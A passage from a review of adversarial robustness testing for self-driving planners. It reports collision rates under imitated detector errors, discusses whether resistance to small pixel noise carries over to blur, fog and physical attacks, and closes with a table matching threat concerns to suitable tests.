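The planner had learned to imitate human driving from recorded drives. The table gives the share of scenes in which its path led to a collision within three seconds.

| Detector | Real detections | Typical imitated errors | Worst found, κ = 1 | Worst found, κ = 2 | Worst found, κ = 3 |
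|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase was 85% (2.8 percentage points), for BEVFormer. The errors mostly affected speed, making the planner brake suddenly or accelerate in stationary traffic.

Hanselmann and colleagues also checked whether the errors were plausible. In successful attacks, errors in position, direction and speed were no larger than those of the real detector, and often smaller. This makes the result more relevant to daily driving than most pixel attacks.

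However, the limit on z has the same form as an L-infinity budget and shares a similar weakness. It is unremarkable for one hidden number to be three standard deviations from its mean, but a scene has thousands of these numbers, and many such values at once would be extremely unlikely. The plausibility check compares the sizes of the errors, not how often the detector would produce that combination of errors. The study compares its attacks only with the most typical errors, so random draws from the imitation model would provide the missing control.

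The method does not yet apply to end-to-end planners, but Hanselmann and colleagues suggest extending it to errors in their learned features.

### Whether robustness to small noise carries over

If a planner that resists small pixel noise also resisted blur, fog and stickers, the small-noise test would be an easy substitute for the other tests. Evidence on whether this resistance carries over is limited and mixed.

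Zimmer and colleagues provide some support for this idea. Adversarial training reduced the digital success rate of their infrared attack from 95% to 63%. They cite the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which trains on small single-step noise, so training on small noise seems to have helped against a much coarser disturbance. But simply smoothing the image reduced the success rate to 62%, which suggests the benefit had little to do with worst-case noise.

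Sahu and colleagues found that Interfuser scored higher than Transfuser under every continuous attack (ghost objects, blur and strips). They attribute the higher scores to a safety controller that checks Interfuser's actions. Such a controller could help against many disturbances without making the image network any more robust.

The same experiments also provide evidence against carry-over. Interfuser scored 70 under continuous ghost objects with a limit of four, close to its normal 74, but only 1.5 under continuous blur. Testing only the faint ghost objects would have missed the weakness to blur. However, SNAL does not calculate its noise for Interfuser, so a white-box attack within the same limit might have done far more damage.

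The planners in the DERAIL study did not rank consistently either. GTRS-DP had the highest collision rate under calculated noise but the smallest increase under the calculated patch.

Training against small noise might even make a planner worse in fog. If a pedestrian is 30 levels brighter than the background, fog with an opacity of 0.8 reduces the difference to six levels. Noise within a budget of eight levels could erase or imitate a figure that faint, so a planner trained to give the same output whatever the noise may learn to ignore pedestrians that faint. This concern is theoretical, and the size of the effect would depend on the planner and its training data.

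No published study seems to have directly measured whether a driving planner's robustness to small pixel noise carries over to other disturbances. One way to measure this would be to test many planners on the same scenes with both white-box noise and natural corruptions, and compare the rankings. With eight planners, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. It would be more informative to train one planner with and without adversarial noise, keeping everything else the same, and run both versions through all the other tests. Until someone does this, evaluators should test each disturbance of concern separately.

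### Matching the test to the concern

| Concern | Suitable test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's choice depends on a very small score margin | White-box noise at several small budgets | Random noise of the same size |
| Sensor noise at night | Random noise that matches the real camera | The same scenes without added noise |
| An intruder rewrites camera frames | Inserted objects and prepared noise, within the intruder's time limit | Replayed or shuffled frames |
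| Someone alters a sign or another object | Printed patterns over a complete approach, with the car's memory and tracking active | An unaltered object and a random pattern |
| Someone projects visible or infrared light | The real camera and its filters, from darkness to full daylight | The same light without a calculated pattern |
| Electromagnetic interference | Closed-loop driving with strips at many positions | Several normal runs, and a run with black images |
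| Sound blurs the image | Closed-loop driving at several blur strengths | Several normal runs |
| Weather, glare or a dirty lens | Natural corruptions at several strengths, including some that cover the hazard | The same corruption elsewhere in the image |
| Mistakes by an object detector | Imitated detector errors, from typical to worst-case | Random draws from the same error model |
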